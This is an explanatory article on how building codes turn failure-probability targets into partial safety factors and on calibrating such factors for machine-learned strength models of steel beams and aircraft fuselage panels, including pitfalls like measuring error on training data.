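# Certifying machine-learned components with partial safety factors and reliability targets

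## How building codes turn a failure target into safety factors

Structural engineers multiply each load by one partial safety factor and divide each strength by another before comparing the two. A code committee or a national authority decides how probable failure may be for a given kind of structure, and specialists then choose factors that keep ordinary designs near that probability. An engineer sizing a school roof applies the factors without calculating a probability. In Europe, the governing document is EN 1990, the head standard of the Eurocodes, a family of design standards whose first generation appeared between 2002 and 2007.

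Regulators now have to judge learned components, whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from a designer's specification. One example is the neural network that finds pedestrians in images from a car's front camera and triggers the emergency brake. Its developers adjusted millions of internal numbers until its outputs matched a large set of labelled images, without specifying what a pedestrian looks like. They can count its errors on test images, but they cannot list all the ways in which it will go wrong on the road. Could a regulator still treat it as a building code treats a beam, by setting a tolerable probability of failure according to the harm, translating that probability into margins, and certifying whatever has those margins? The answer depends on the details of the structural method, because much of its success relies on properties of beams and loads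 that are easy to take for granted.

### The margin and its probability

A limit state is the boundary beyond which a structure no longer meets a stated requirement. A floor can reach one limit state by sagging too far and another by breaking. For breaking, engineers write the limit state as a subtraction:

g = R − E

R is the resistance, for instance the bending moment a beam can carry, and E is the load effect, the bending moment the loads produce in it. Both have the same unit, and a negative g means failure. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) uses a fuller version that includes an error term for each of R and E, because the formula for strength and the calculation that works out the bending in a beam from the snow on a roof are both imperfect.

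Strength and load effect both vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the strength of a type of beam averages 300 kilonewton-metres with a standard deviation of 30, and that the largest load effect in fifty years averages 150 with a standard deviation of 25. If both are normally distributed and independent, the margin g (strength minus load effect) averages 150 and has a standard deviation of √(30² + 25²), or about 39. The average margin is therefore 150/39, or 3.84, standard deviations above zero, and this number is the reliability index β. The failure probability is P = Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. For this beam, P is about 6 in 100,000 over the fifty years. When the distributions are not normal or the limit state is curved, P is harder to compute, but β still corresponds to P in the same way, so a larger β means a lower failure probability.

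If this beam fails, the most likely combination is a strength and a load effect of about 211 each, which engineers call the design point. There, the strength is 2.95 of its standard deviations below its average, and the load effect is 2.46 of its standard deviations above its average. Dividing these distances by β gives the sensitivity factors α, 0.77 for strength and 0.64 for load effect, which express how much of the improbability each variable contributes. Code writers cannot compute α for every beam, so they fix a standard value, which is 0.8 for strength.

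The standard deviations in such a calculation reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (2026) describes them in the usual terms as aleatory uncertainty, which is natural variability, and epistemic uncertainty, which is incomplete knowledge. The average strength of a new alloy after six tests is uncertain for epistemic reasons, so sixty more tests will narrow it, but no amount of testing will make the snowfall of a winter thirty years ahead predictable, because that uncertainty is aleatory. In practice, both enter the calculation of β in the same way, by widening the distribution of R or E.

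Safety factors also account for model uncertainty, the scatter and bias of reality relative to a model's prediction. EN 1990 gives a procedure for measuring it in strength formulas. Analysts predict the strength of each test specimen with the formula, break the specimen, and fit a single correction for the average bias. They then divide each measured strength by its corrected prediction, calculate the coefficient of variation of these ratios (their standard deviation divided by their mean), and combine it with the scatter of the material itself. With fewer than a hundred tests, they apply a larger multiplier to the model error, so the design needs more material. The results vary widely between kinds of structure. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) adopts values in which steel beams in bending are 15% stronger than predicted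 on average, with a scatter of 5%, while pile foundations show no average bias and a scatter of 20%. The procedure is the same whether the formula came from mechanics or from a curve fitted to old tests.

### Consequence classes and their targets

A hospital needs a higher β than a grain silo because its failure would have worse consequences. The first generation of EN 1990 sets a target β for each of three consequence classes: CC1 (low), CC2 (medium) and CC3 (high). *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists the β values below, and the failure probabilities follow from P = Φ(−β).

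| Class | β, one year | Failure probability, one year | β, fifty years | Failure probability, fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 4.2 | 1.3 in 100,000 | 3.3 | 4.8 in 10,000 |
| CC2 | 4.7 | 1.3 in 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 7.2 in 100,000 |
| CC3 | 5.2 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 4.3 | 8.5 in 1,000,000 |

The one-year and fifty-year columns describe roughly the same structure over different periods. An annual failure probability of 1.3 in a million adds up to 6.5 in 100,000 over fifty independent years, which is a β of about 3.8. Nadolski and colleagues state that the match holds when failures in individual years are independent. A building's failures are not quite independent, because the same weak beam stands through every winter, so the real fifty-year probability is lower than the multiplication gives. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends moving EN 1990 to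 the one-year period altogether.

The second generation of Eurocodes, which began with the 2023 edition of EN 1990, ties consequence classes less closely to target values of β. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*, calls β = 3.8 the "central" reference value and says national authorities are responsible for choosing targets, with guidance in an informative annex. Five classes, CC0 to CC4, replace the three, and designers may use provisions other than the Eurocodes for CC0. For the March 2026 amendment, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) lists main changes to towers, silos, cranes, coastal structures and some load combinations, but no new targets. The value of 3.8 for medium consequences therefore remains a common reference, but the class values in the table come from the first generation, which the United Kingdom, for one, will withdraw in March 2028.

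Other bodies set different targets. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of reliability specialists, publishes one-year targets that depend on the cost of safety as well as the consequences of failure. JCSS's *Target Reliability* classes those consequences as minor for silos and masts, moderate for offices and apartment buildings, and large for hospitals, theatres and main bridges.

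| Relative cost of a safety measure | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The JCSS marks a β of 4.2 as the most common case. The Eurocode figure for an ordinary building over one year is 4.7, which means a failure probability about ten times lower for a similar kind of building. Because β depends on the distributions used to calculate it, this difference doesn't show that European offices are ten times safer than the JCSS thinks necessary. Nadolski and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 2394 for the rule that a failure probability is meaningful only together with the models that produced it.

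### From the target to a factor

A designer needs a number to divide by. The code supplies it by way of two values of the strength. The characteristic value, Rk, is a stated fractile, usually the strength that 95% of specimens exceed. The design value, Rd, is the much lower strength near which failure becomes likeliest in a structure that only just meets the target. The partial factor is the ratio between them:

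γ = Rk / Rd

Take a strength with a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm is normal, and a coefficient of variation V of 15%. To a close approximation the 5% fractile lies at exp(−1.645 · 0.15) times the median, which is 0.78. The design value lies αβ standard deviations down. With α = 0.8 and β = 3.8, that is 3.04 standard deviations, at exp(−3.04 · 0.15) times the median, or 0.63; about one specimen in 850 is weaker. The ratio gives

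γ = exp(0.8 · 3.8 · 0.15 − 1.645 · 0.15) ≈ 1.23

The same calculation gives about 1.31 for β = 4.3, the target for CC3, and about 1.16 for β = 3.3. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* uses the same formula, arranged slightly differently, but only for coefficients of variation up to 20%.

The example is close to a real material, glued laminated timber. Köhler and colleagues give its strength a scatter of 15%, and its Eurocode factor is 1.25. They also give the formula for its bending strength a model uncertainty of 10%, which raises the combined scatter to 18% and the calculated factor to about 1.35. The code's factor need not match the calculated one, with or without model uncertainty, because committees also had to respect past practice. But the comparison shows that a 10% uncertainty in the formula raises the required strength by about a tenth.

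A large gain in safety takes little extra material. Going from CC2 to CC3 makes failure more than eight times rarer and, on the strength side, requires 6% more strength. The loads need some increase too, and Denmark puts the whole difference there. Its national annex, Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2024), sets a load multiplier of 1.1 for CC3 and 1.0 for the lower classes. Such small increases are enough only because the tail of the distribution is thin, so a small step further out leaves very few specimens beyond it. The developer of a pedestrian detector has no obvious equivalent to adding 6% more steel.

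The thin tail is also an assumption. If the strength in the example had a normal distribution with the same average and the same 15% scatter, the factor for β = 3.8 would be about 1.38 instead of 1.23. Tests on a few dozen specimens could hardly distinguish the two distributions, because they differ most where there are almost no data. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* makes the same point by fixing the factor at 1.60 and calculating β in three ways for an invented component with normally distributed inputs. The simplified Eurocode method gave β = 4.29, an iterative search for the design point gave 3.66, and a simulation aimed at the failure region gave 3.57. The failure probabilities for the highest and lowest values differ by a factor of about twenty.

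A factor also has to be interpreted together with its characteristic value. Structural steel has a factor of 1.00, but its safety margin is already included in the characteristic value. The nominal strength that designers use for steel is far below the usual 5% fractile; in the statistics of Köhler and colleagues, only about one specimen in ten thousand is weaker than this nominal strength.

Loads work the other way up. For snow and wind the characteristic value is one that the yearly maximum exceeds with a probability of 2%, and the factor multiplies it. A basic Eurocode check for one permanent and one variable load then reads

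Rk / γM ≥ γG · Gk + γQ · Qk

with γG = 1.35 for permanent loads and γQ = 1.5 for variable ones. If the self-weight of a roof produces a characteristic moment of 40 kilonewton-metres in a laminated beam and snow produces 30, the right-hand side is 99, and the beam needs a characteristic strength of at least 99 · 1.25, about 124, before adjustments for damp and for the duration of the load. That is the whole of the safety calculation as most designers meet it.

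### Calibration over many designs

The same pair of load factors has to serve both steel frames in windy places and concrete floors under bookshelves, so no pair can give every design the target β. Committees look for factors that come close on average, which is called calibration. In *Target Reliability II*, Köhler presents the choice of β itself as a game between the code writer and chance. The code writer first picks the target, without knowing which structures will come up. Chance then picks a structure, a designer dimensions it to meet the target, and chance picks the strength and load that actually occur.

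Nadolski and colleagues set out the calibration of factors as a loop. They select typical members, three kinds of leading variable load (snow, wind and the load from use of the building) and nine ratios of variable to total load. They size each member so that it just passes the check with a trial set of factors, and compute its β from the probability distributions. Then they add up the squared distances from the target,

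O(γ) = Σ w · (β_target − β)²

where the weight w reflects how common each situation is in practice. They change the factors and repeat until the sum stops falling. They also try an alternative sum in which a shortfall from the target counts for more than an excess.

Köhler and colleagues checked how close the present factors come to the target β of 3.8 by evaluating 810 design situations across nine combinations of material and failure mode. They again weighted the situations, so that concrete floors count for more than aluminium beams. With the simplest of the three load rules that countries may choose between, the weighted average β was 3.74. Individual situations ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and about 3 in a million over fifty years. The other two load rules gave lower averages, 3.51 and 3.48, with slightly less scatter. A study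 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) of members designed to the choices of individual countries found an even wider range, from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom.

The scatter is partly due to using so few factors. When Köhler and colleagues used a computer to choose separate factors for each type of load, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The new factors were 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for loads from use, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. Snow varies much more from year to year than the weight of concrete does, and a single factor of 1.5 doesn't reflect that. European code writers have nevertheless kept 1.35 and 1.5. Formichi quotes the reasons from JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024): the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record gives no urgent reason for change,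 and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe the discussion of targets and load factors as ongoing.

A reliability target in a building code therefore applies to the average of a large and varied set of designs. A beam that passes the check belongs to a set whose average β is near 3.8, but its own β may be higher or lower. This is tolerable when thousands of designers produce thousands of different roofs, some stronger than average and some weaker. It is less acceptable when one design goes into a million identical products.

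### Past practice and the price of safety

According to Vrouwenvelder, codes had no formal reliability targets before about 1970. Researchers worked on them over the next fifteen years, and targets entered codes of practice after 1985. A 1981 German publication by König and Hosser already gave target β values of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for fifty years, which EN 1990 later adopted for medium consequences. In much of the work on targets, specialists calculated the β of structures built to older rules, found that society seemed content with those structures, and made that β a requirement. Nadolski and colleagues observe that the recommended factors in Europe, the United States and Canada still come mostly from a mixture of such comparisons with older codes and simple statistical rules, and that this has made designs too conservative in some cases and unsafe in others.

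Past practice can justify a target only where there is a record of how similar structures performed under similar loads. Beams have such a record from generations of buildings. Köhler and colleagues also appeal to past practice when they find average reliabilities below the target, noting that countries have applied the three load rules for about twenty years and nobody has reported more failures as a result.

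The other source is a balance of cost against risk. Vrouwenvelder reduces it to a few lines. Let X be the amount of extra strength, C1 its price per unit, Cf the cost of a failure and n the number of years at risk. If the yearly failure probability falls off as exp(−X/a), the total expected cost is

C = C0 + C1 · X + n · Cf · exp(−X/a)

where C0 is the cost of building without the extra strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest yearly failure probability:

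P = a · C1 / (n · Cf)

The optimal probability of failure, P, is proportional to the cost of added safety divided by the cost of a failure. To use made-up but plausible figures, suppose that making failure 2.7 times rarer (the number e) costs 0.2% of the construction price, that a failure costs four times the construction price, and that the building stands for fifty years. P is then 0.002/(4 × 50), or one in 100,000 a year. This corresponds to a β of about 4.3, close to the 4.2 that the JCSS recommends for ordinary buildings.

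A target chosen only to minimise cost could let too many people die. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) therefore adds a lower limit. Society should keep paying for more strength as long as saving one more life this way costs less than it is willing and able to spend on saving a life elsewhere. A design must meet this limit even where minimising cost alone would require less strength. Vrouwenvelder mentions a simpler limit on individual risk, a multiple of 1 in 100,000 per year. The multiple depends on the cost of safety and on how voluntary the exposure is.

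The JCSS advises a lower reliability target where loads or strengths are very uncertain, with coefficients of variation above 40%, as in many earthquake cases, because high reliability would then cost too much. A regulator who applied this economic reasoning to a learned component whose errors are difficult and expensive to reduce would set a weaker requirement for the component that is hardest to trust, with only the life-safety limit to constrain it. For exceptional structures, engineers analyse the risk of the particular case instead of relying on the standard targets. Similarly, regulators in other industries ask for risk to be as low as is reasonably practicable instead of setting a fixed number.

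### Notional probability and gross error

A β of 3.8 corresponds to about 7 failures per 100,000 structures in fifty years. Engineers call this probability notional, and accident statistics should not be expected to match it. The calculation covers scatter in materials, loads and models, but not human errors such as a draughtsman misplacing a decimal point or a contractor omitting half the reinforcement. Formichi reproduces the note in the current EN 1990 that the document "does not make allowance for gross human errors", and the JCSS excludes failures from human error or ignorance from its targets. Ignorance includes failure modes that nobody had listed, such as the wind-driven twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows bridge in 1940.

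Gross errors, which the calculation omits, can cause more failures than everything it includes. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in a thousand has a gross error and that one in ten of those designs fails. Gross errors then add 10 failures in 100,000, more than the notional figure of 7 in 100,000.

Köhler gives a good reason for leaving out gross errors, even though they may account for the greater part of the failure probability. The cheapest amount of strength depends on how fast the failure probability falls as the designer adds strength, not on its absolute level. If half the reinforcement is missing, a slightly deeper beam will hardly help, so gross error adds nearly the same probability to every option and does not change the best choice. This argument is sound for gross errors, but it fails for errors mild enough for a larger safety factor to absorb.

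The remedy for gross errors is to have people check the work. The JCSS pairs quality measures against these errors with a failure target that holds only if the measures are in place. An annex to the current EN 1990 sets out grades of design quality, design checking, workmanship and inspection during construction. BSI's edition of the standard opens by assuming that qualified and experienced people design and build the structure under adequate supervision, and that its owner inspects it, maintains it and uses it as intended. A separate clause on robustness requires that an unforeseen event not cause disproportionate damage. This clause is the code's main protection against events it does not list, and it sets no value for the reliability index β.

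Structural engineers can separate error from scatter because they can usually recognise an error, such as a wrong drawing or a missing bar. This is harder with a learned component. Wrongly labelling a batch of training images is a human mistake that affects the component's behaviour, but a tester sees only somewhat lower accuracy. A reviewer cannot find the mistake by reading the design, because a learned component has no design that can be read like a structural drawing.

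### The conditions behind the method

The step from a failure target to a safety factor depends on four conditions, none of which a learned component meets automatically:

- There is a measurable margin. Strength and load effect share a unit, so an engineer can state how far a beam is from failure and can add distance by adding material.
- Somebody has listed the failure modes. Each has its own limit state, and a mode without one receives no factor.
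- The distributions are known, including the shape of the tails, where the factor does its work and data are scarce.
- The population is stable: the beams, loads and workmanship of the coming decades resemble those that supplied the statistics.

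## Learned strength models for steel beams and aircraft parts

A learned formula for the strength of a beam nearly meets all four conditions. It predicts strength in the same unit as the load effect, so an engineer can divide the prediction by a partial factor and choose a heavier beam if the result is too low. Engineers can list the failure modes from structural mechanics, laboratories can measure the scatter, and next year's steel will resemble this year's. Researchers have therefore calculated partial factors for learned strength models with the procedure that writers of design codes use for ordinary formulas.

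Many ordinary formulas are also fits to data. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (Naser, 2025) gives as examples the rules for the shear strength of concrete and the length of bar needed to anchor reinforcement, which engineers derived more from tests and judgement than from physical law. Engineers trust these rules because the profession has refined them over decades and because anyone can trace the influence of each variable. A model made of many decision trees has neither advantage. This hardly matters when calculating a partial factor, since the procedure requires only the model's predictions and measured strengths to compare them with.

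### A model for beams with holes

Cellular beams are steel I-beams with a row of round holes through the web, the vertical plate between the two flanges. The holes save weight and let pipes and ducts pass through the floor, but they add ways for the beam to fail. Besides bending or shearing as a whole, the beam can buckle or shear in the narrow posts of steel between the holes, or distort locally above and below a hole (Vierendeel bending). These failure modes interact and are hard to capture with simple formulas.

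In *Probabilistic resistance predictions of laterally restrained cellular steel beams*, Degtyarev, Hicks and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 14,094 computer simulations of such beams. Each simulation divides the beam into small elements and finds the largest uniform load it can carry, allowing for yielding, initial crookedness and the stresses locked into the steel. The simulated beams differ in depth, span, plate thickness, hole size, hole spacing and steel grade. In all the simulations, a steel floor deck holds the top flange in place, so the beam cannot fail by twisting sideways.

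The learning method, natural gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the web is thicker than 10.5 mm. The method predicts both an average strength and a standard deviation, but Degtyarev and colleagues concede that the standard deviation has little benefit in practical design, which uses a single strength. They treat the average as the nominal strength and derive the partial factor for it.

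The model reproduces the simulations closely. Over the whole database, the ratio of simulated to predicted strength averages 1.00, with a scatter of 1.4%. The lowest ratio is 0.83, which is the worst error on the unsafe side, and the highest is 1.09. Each input also affects the predicted strength in the direction expected from mechanics. Longer spans and closer holes lower it, and thicker plates raise it.

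### From prediction errors to a factor

The EN 1990 procedure for measuring model uncertainty is in Annex D of the standard, which also turns the result into a design strength. Ferreira, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Five Machine Learning Models Predicting the Global Shear Capacity*, write out the formulas for learned models of another type of beam. With r_e for a measured strength and r_t for the predicted one, the correction for average bias is

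b = Σ(r_e · r_t) / Σ(r_t²)

The model's scatter, V_δ, is the coefficient of variation of the corrected ratios r_e / (b · r_t). The analyst calculates it from the logarithms of these ratios.

The inputs vary as well, because real steel is stronger or weaker than its grade and real plates are thicker or thinner than on the drawing. To find out how much this matters, Degtyarev and colleagues draw 10,000 random sets of inputs and run the learned model on each. The scatter of the resulting predictions is V_rt. The two scatters combine as

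V_r² = (1 + V_δ²)(1 + V_rt²) − 1

which for small values is nearly the sum of the squares. If r_m is the prediction for average inputs and Q = √ln(1 + V_r²), the design strength with many tests is

r_d = b · r_m · exp(−3.04 · Q − 0.5 · Q²)

The number 3.04 is the product of 0.8 and the target β of 3.8. Degtyarev and colleagues divide the nominal prediction by r_d to get the partial factor.

For beams of S355 steel, which has a nominal yield strength of 355 megapascals (MPa), the scatter is 8.8% from the inputs and 1.3% from the model, or 8.9% combined. This makes the exponential about 0.76. Because real steel is usually stronger than its nominal strength, the prediction for average inputs is about 26% higher than the prediction for nominal inputs. The design strength is therefore 0.76 × 1.26, or about 0.96, times the nominal prediction. The reciprocal of 0.96 is about 1.04. Degtyarev and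 colleagues, who ran the analysis for every beam, report 1.05.

| Steel grade | Scatter from inputs | Scatter of the model | Factor from Annex D | Factor from iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S275 | 5.6% | 1.4% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| S355 | 8.8% | 1.3% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| S460 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| All three | | | 1.05 | 1.09 |

The last column comes from an iterative search for the design point that treats strength and loads together. The methods' results differ most for S460, the strongest steel, where the Annex D method gives almost no scatter from the inputs. This cannot be right for real beams, because a slightly thinner web or weaker steel always changes the strength a little.

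This is probably because the model uses decision trees. *Design provision assessment for the resistance of laterally restrained cellular steel beams* (Degtyarev, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) lists the values used in the database: three yield strengths (275, 355 and 460 MPa), three web thicknesses (9, 12 and 15 mm), and three or four values for every other property. A decision tree can split only between values that occur in the training data, and its prediction is constant between splits. Much S275 steel is strong enough to fall above the split between 275 and 355 MPa, so the model predicts roughly the strength of S355 for it. In the same way, it predicts roughly the strength of S460 for much S355 steel. The 26% gain in these two grades is close to the 29% step from one grade to the next. There is no split above 460 MPa, so neither the variation nor the extra strength of real S460 steel affects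 the prediction.

Flat steps would also matter in ordinary use. The model would probably predict the same strength for an 11 mm web as for a 12 mm web, which is about 9% too high where strength is proportional to web thickness. Test beams from the same grid cannot reveal this error, because none of them has an 11 mm web.

For Europe, Degtyarev and colleagues recommend a factor of 1.09 for all grades. Their own search gave 1.27 for S460, so beams of that grade designed with 1.09 would miss the target, although part of the 1.27 probably reflects extra strength that the model does not account for.

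American designers either multiply the strength by a resistance factor φ and increase the loads, or divide the strength by a single safety factor Ω and leave the loads unchanged. The recommended values are φ = 0.87 and Ω = 1.69, slightly stricter than the 0.90 and 1.67 in the American guide for these beams. The formula for φ uses a target β of 3.0 and takes the square root of the sum of four squared scatters: 10% for material, 5% for fabrication, 1.4% for the model and up to 17% for the loads. Setting the model's scatter to zero changes φ by less than 0.2%.

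### Existing formulas and composite beams

European design rules for cellular beams use a factor of 1.00. In a 2025 assessment, Degtyarev and colleagues tested these rules on the same 14,094 simulated beams. The Annex D method gave factors above 1.00 for many failure modes. The iterative search supported 1.00 for every mode except the buckling of web posts under EN 1993-1-13, the new European standard for beams with openings, and they recommend a stricter buckling curve for that case. A learned model with a factor of 1.09 would therefore replace formulas whose own factor is open to doubt.

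The learned model is also much more accurate than the formulas, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because two papers differ on how accurate the formulas are. In the 2024 comparison, the European rules' predictions scatter by 65% or more around the simulations, and the American guide's by 18%. In the 2025 assessment, the European rules predict strength reasonably well, and the American guide's predictions scatter more. The American guide is conservative on average in both papers, so a calibrated learned model could save steel where that guide is now used.

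Ferreira and colleagues studied cellular beams that carry precast hollow-core concrete slabs, a combination for which they found no design rules. They used 240 simulations to train five machine-learned models and to derive an explicit equation by evolutionary search. The partial factors range only from 1.255 to 1.265, although the scatter of the predictions runs from 2.9% for the best model to 5.3% for the worst. Concrete strength alone has a scatter of 12%, and the inputs together reach about 16%, so a few more per cent from the model barely change the total, and a regulator could not tell a good model from a mediocre one by the factors alone.

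The two studies divide different quantities by the design value, so the difference between 1.25 and 1.09 does not show that one group built a better model. Ferreira and colleagues use the characteristic strength, which gives a partial factor of 1.25 for their composite beams. The average strength of those beams is about 1.66 times the design value.

### Where the error is measured

A model usually predicts the examples it was trained on better than new ones, so calculating V_δ from the training examples understates the scatter and makes the factor too small. Ferreira and colleagues derived their factors from all 240 simulated beams, including the 168 used for training. Their best model, CatBoost, left 0.3% of the variance in strength unexplained on the training beams and 6.1% on the other 72. If strengths vary about equally in both groups, the scatter was about 1% on the training beams and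 5% on the new ones, which together give the published 2.9%. Using 5% would raise the factor only from 1.255 to about 1.26, again because the concrete's variability dominates. The same mistake would change the factor more for steel beams, whose inputs vary less.

Testing a model on beams held back at random can also understate its error. *Beyond development* (Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues, 2024) shows this with 3,512 simulations of thin steel channels with slotted webs. The two most important inputs, steel thickness and slot length, occur in only nine combinations, so a beam held back at random shares both values with many beams in the training data. Holding back whole combinations instead raised the typical error of a random forest, another model made of decision trees, from 11,927 to 27,240. The error of a more finely tuned forest rose from 5,591 to 37,320, while that of a simple linear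 model with only two inputs rose from 20,356 to 24,106. The linear model was therefore less accurate than both forests on the random test but more accurate on unfamiliar combinations, even in the middle of the range.

An invented steel beam whose inputs contribute a scatter of 6% shows the effect on the factor. The table below uses CatBoost's approximate scatter on training beams and on new beams, then multiplies the 5% by 2.3, the ratio found for the untuned forest. The required divisor is the average strength divided by the design strength.

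| Where the analyst measures the error | Scatter of the model | Required divisor | Beams below the design value with a divisor of 1.205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training beams | 1% | 1.205 | 1 in 850 |
| On beams held back at random | 5% | 1.271 | 1 in 110 |
| On unfamiliar combinations | 11% | 1.474 | 1 in 13 |

An analyst who trusts the training error would expect one beam in 850 to be weaker than its design value. If designers mostly use unfamiliar combinations, the real share would be one in 13.

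Simulations cause a similar problem when they replace physical tests. In the study of steel cellular beams, V_δ measures how closely the learned model matches the simulations, and the reliability calculation treats those simulations as experiments. The simulations were compared with only ten physical tests, in which the measured strengths averaged 99% of the simulated ones, with a scatter of 2.2%. This scatter is larger than the 1.4% that the learned model adds.

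The consequence is clearest for the S460 beams, whose Annex D factor of 1.04 covers only the 1.4%. Adding the bias and scatter of the simulations raises it to about 1.09. If the simulation error is given the larger multiplier for small test series, about 4.5 instead of 3.04 for ten tests, the factor rises to about 1.12. Even this assumes that the ten tests represent the beams in the database. But the tested beams were smaller, carried concentrated loads instead of uniform ones, and failed in only three of the five possible modes. Degtyarev and colleagues knew of no suitable tests for the other two.

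Ferreira and colleagues include a 2.5% scatter between experiments and simulations, but their evidence consists of seven tests on composite beams, four with web openings and three with hollow-core slabs. For a beam with both features, they rely on the simulation to combine the two effects correctly.

Models trained on physical tests fit their data less closely than models trained on simulations, but their results are more credible. Mellios and Spyridis (2025), in *Machine Learning for Probabilistic Analysis of Concrete Structures*, collected 501 laboratory tests in which a column punched through a flat concrete slab. Their learned model explains 96% of the variance in the failure load, compared with 95% for the Eurocode formula, and reduces the typical error from 170 to 123 kilonewtons. Both methods gave acceptable values of β in the four cases they checked, and the learned model generally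 allowed lighter designs. The cellular-beam model, by comparison, explains 99.9% of the variance in its simulations. Concrete is more variable than steel, but part of the difference arises because simulations leave out the irregularities of real specimens and test rigs.

### Reserve factors for a fuselage

Aircraft designers use learned models mainly for speed. They must check thousands of panels under many combinations of load, and each check takes a lengthy calculation. The result is a reserve factor, which in its simplest form is the stress the material can bear divided by the stress the load causes. A value below 1 means the part fails the check. *GTApprox* (2016) describes one such model, which was used in the preliminary sizing of composite structures for the Airbus A350 XWB. The model's specification required an error of at most 5% in at least 95% of the cases with a reserve factor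 near 1, where an error could change whether the part passes.

*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much fuller, ten-step validation procedure developed by Airbus and university researchers. Its example is a neural network for fuselage panels, which consist of thin skin stiffened by lengthwise stringers and ring-shaped frames. The network uses 26 inputs describing the loads, the manoeuvre and the location to predict reserve factors for six failure modes, including several kinds of buckling. The reserve factors range from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (very low risk).

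Before they judge the network's accuracy, Lacasa and colleagues check whether the test data can reveal its errors. Neural networks interpolate better than they extrapolate, so a test case should lie within the region that the training data cover. To check this, they sort the training cases into about 800 groups with the same categorical inputs, such as the same frame and stringer. If more than 5% of the test cases have a combination of these inputs that never occurs in training, the division into training and test data fails the check. They use this method instead of testing whether each case lies within the smallest convex shape around the training points, because that takes a lot of computation with so many inputs and cases, and the shape can contain large holes without any data.

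Within each group, the method measures the distance from a test case to its nearest training case and compares it with the usual distances between training cases. A test case beyond the 97.5th percentile of those distances is isolated, so the network has little basis for a prediction. One below the 2.5th percentile is almost a copy of a training case, so an accurate prediction for it proves little. At least 95% of the test cases must fall between the two limits. The same distance could warn an engineer during design that a new panel is far from the training cases. It would not have revealed the flat steps in the beam model, though, because in a regular grid the test beams are about as far from the training beams as the training beams are from one another.

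Overestimating a panel's reserve factor can lead to a weak panel, while underestimating it only adds weight. An ordinary average error treats the two alike, so *Towards certification* keeps the sign of each error and looks for the inputs that produce the large ones. A few stringer positions had much more scatter than the rest. Engineers can add training cases for these positions or ask a stress specialist whether the physics there is unusually difficult. Errors also grow with the reserve factor, so they are largest for panels with plenty of strength to spare. A single average over all panels would hide this favourable pattern.

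The researchers use the distribution of errors to construct an interval around each prediction, from 0.045 below to 0.048 above, that should contain the correct reserve factor at least 90% of the time. An engineer who designs to the lower end still accepts an unsafe error in about one case in twenty, whereas a Eurocode design value allows about one in 850. Subtracting 0.045 from a prediction therefore gives less protection than a partial factor, although the interval is a useful measure of accuracy.

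### Rare large errors

The network explains 99.9% of the variance over about a million test cases, and most of its errors are smaller than 0.01. A few errors are very large, and some of these are on the unsafe side. Lacasa and colleagues fitted three standard distributions to the errors, and statistical tests rejected all of them. The normal distribution and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, both underestimate the number of extreme errors. The Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, greatly overestimates it. A more flexible four-parameter distribution passed one of the tests.

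The size of a safety margin depends heavily on the distribution assumed for the prediction errors. If one prediction in twenty is too high by more than 0.045, as in this study, and the margin must cover all but one prediction in 850, the margin is 0.08 with a normal distribution, 0.12 with a Laplace distribution, and 1.9 with a Cauchy distribution, which is more than a third of the whole scale. With a million test cases, an engineer doesn't need to assume a distribution, because about 1,200 errors lie beyond the required point and can be counted. Testing that many cases is feasible only because the reference values are calculated, and the count therefore leaves out any difference between the calculation and a real panel. An engineer with 500 laboratory tests has to choose a distribution for the tail.

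Cellular beams have the same problem on a smaller scale. Degtyarev and colleagues concluded that the ratios of simulated to predicted strength follow a lognormal distribution. With a scatter of 1.4%, the worst of 14,094 beams should then be about 5% weaker than predicted, but it is 17% weaker, about thirteen standard deviations from the average. Dividing its predicted strength by the model's partial factor of 1.09 still gives a design strength a tenth higher than the simulated strength. The load factors and the usual surplus strength of steel might well keep such a beam from failing.

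The beams in a database that the model predicts worst are therefore worth examining one by one before anyone accepts the factor. If they share a feature, such as very thin posts between the holes, the developer can simulate more such beams, exclude them, or give them a larger factor. A larger factor for all beams would waste steel on thousands of designs whose strength the model already predicts to within a few per cent.

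### Disagreement and the edge of the data

Two models can have the same average error and still give different answers for a particular structure. Esteghamati and colleagues show this using 164 laboratory tests of reinforced concrete walls. They trained two random forests to predict how far a wall can sway in an earthquake. Both use the wall's slenderness, but their other three inputs differ. One relies on the spacing of the reinforcement and the shape of the wall's edge zones, the other on the steel's properties and the amount of reinforcement. On new walls, the forests explain 51% and 52% of the variance and have the same typical error.

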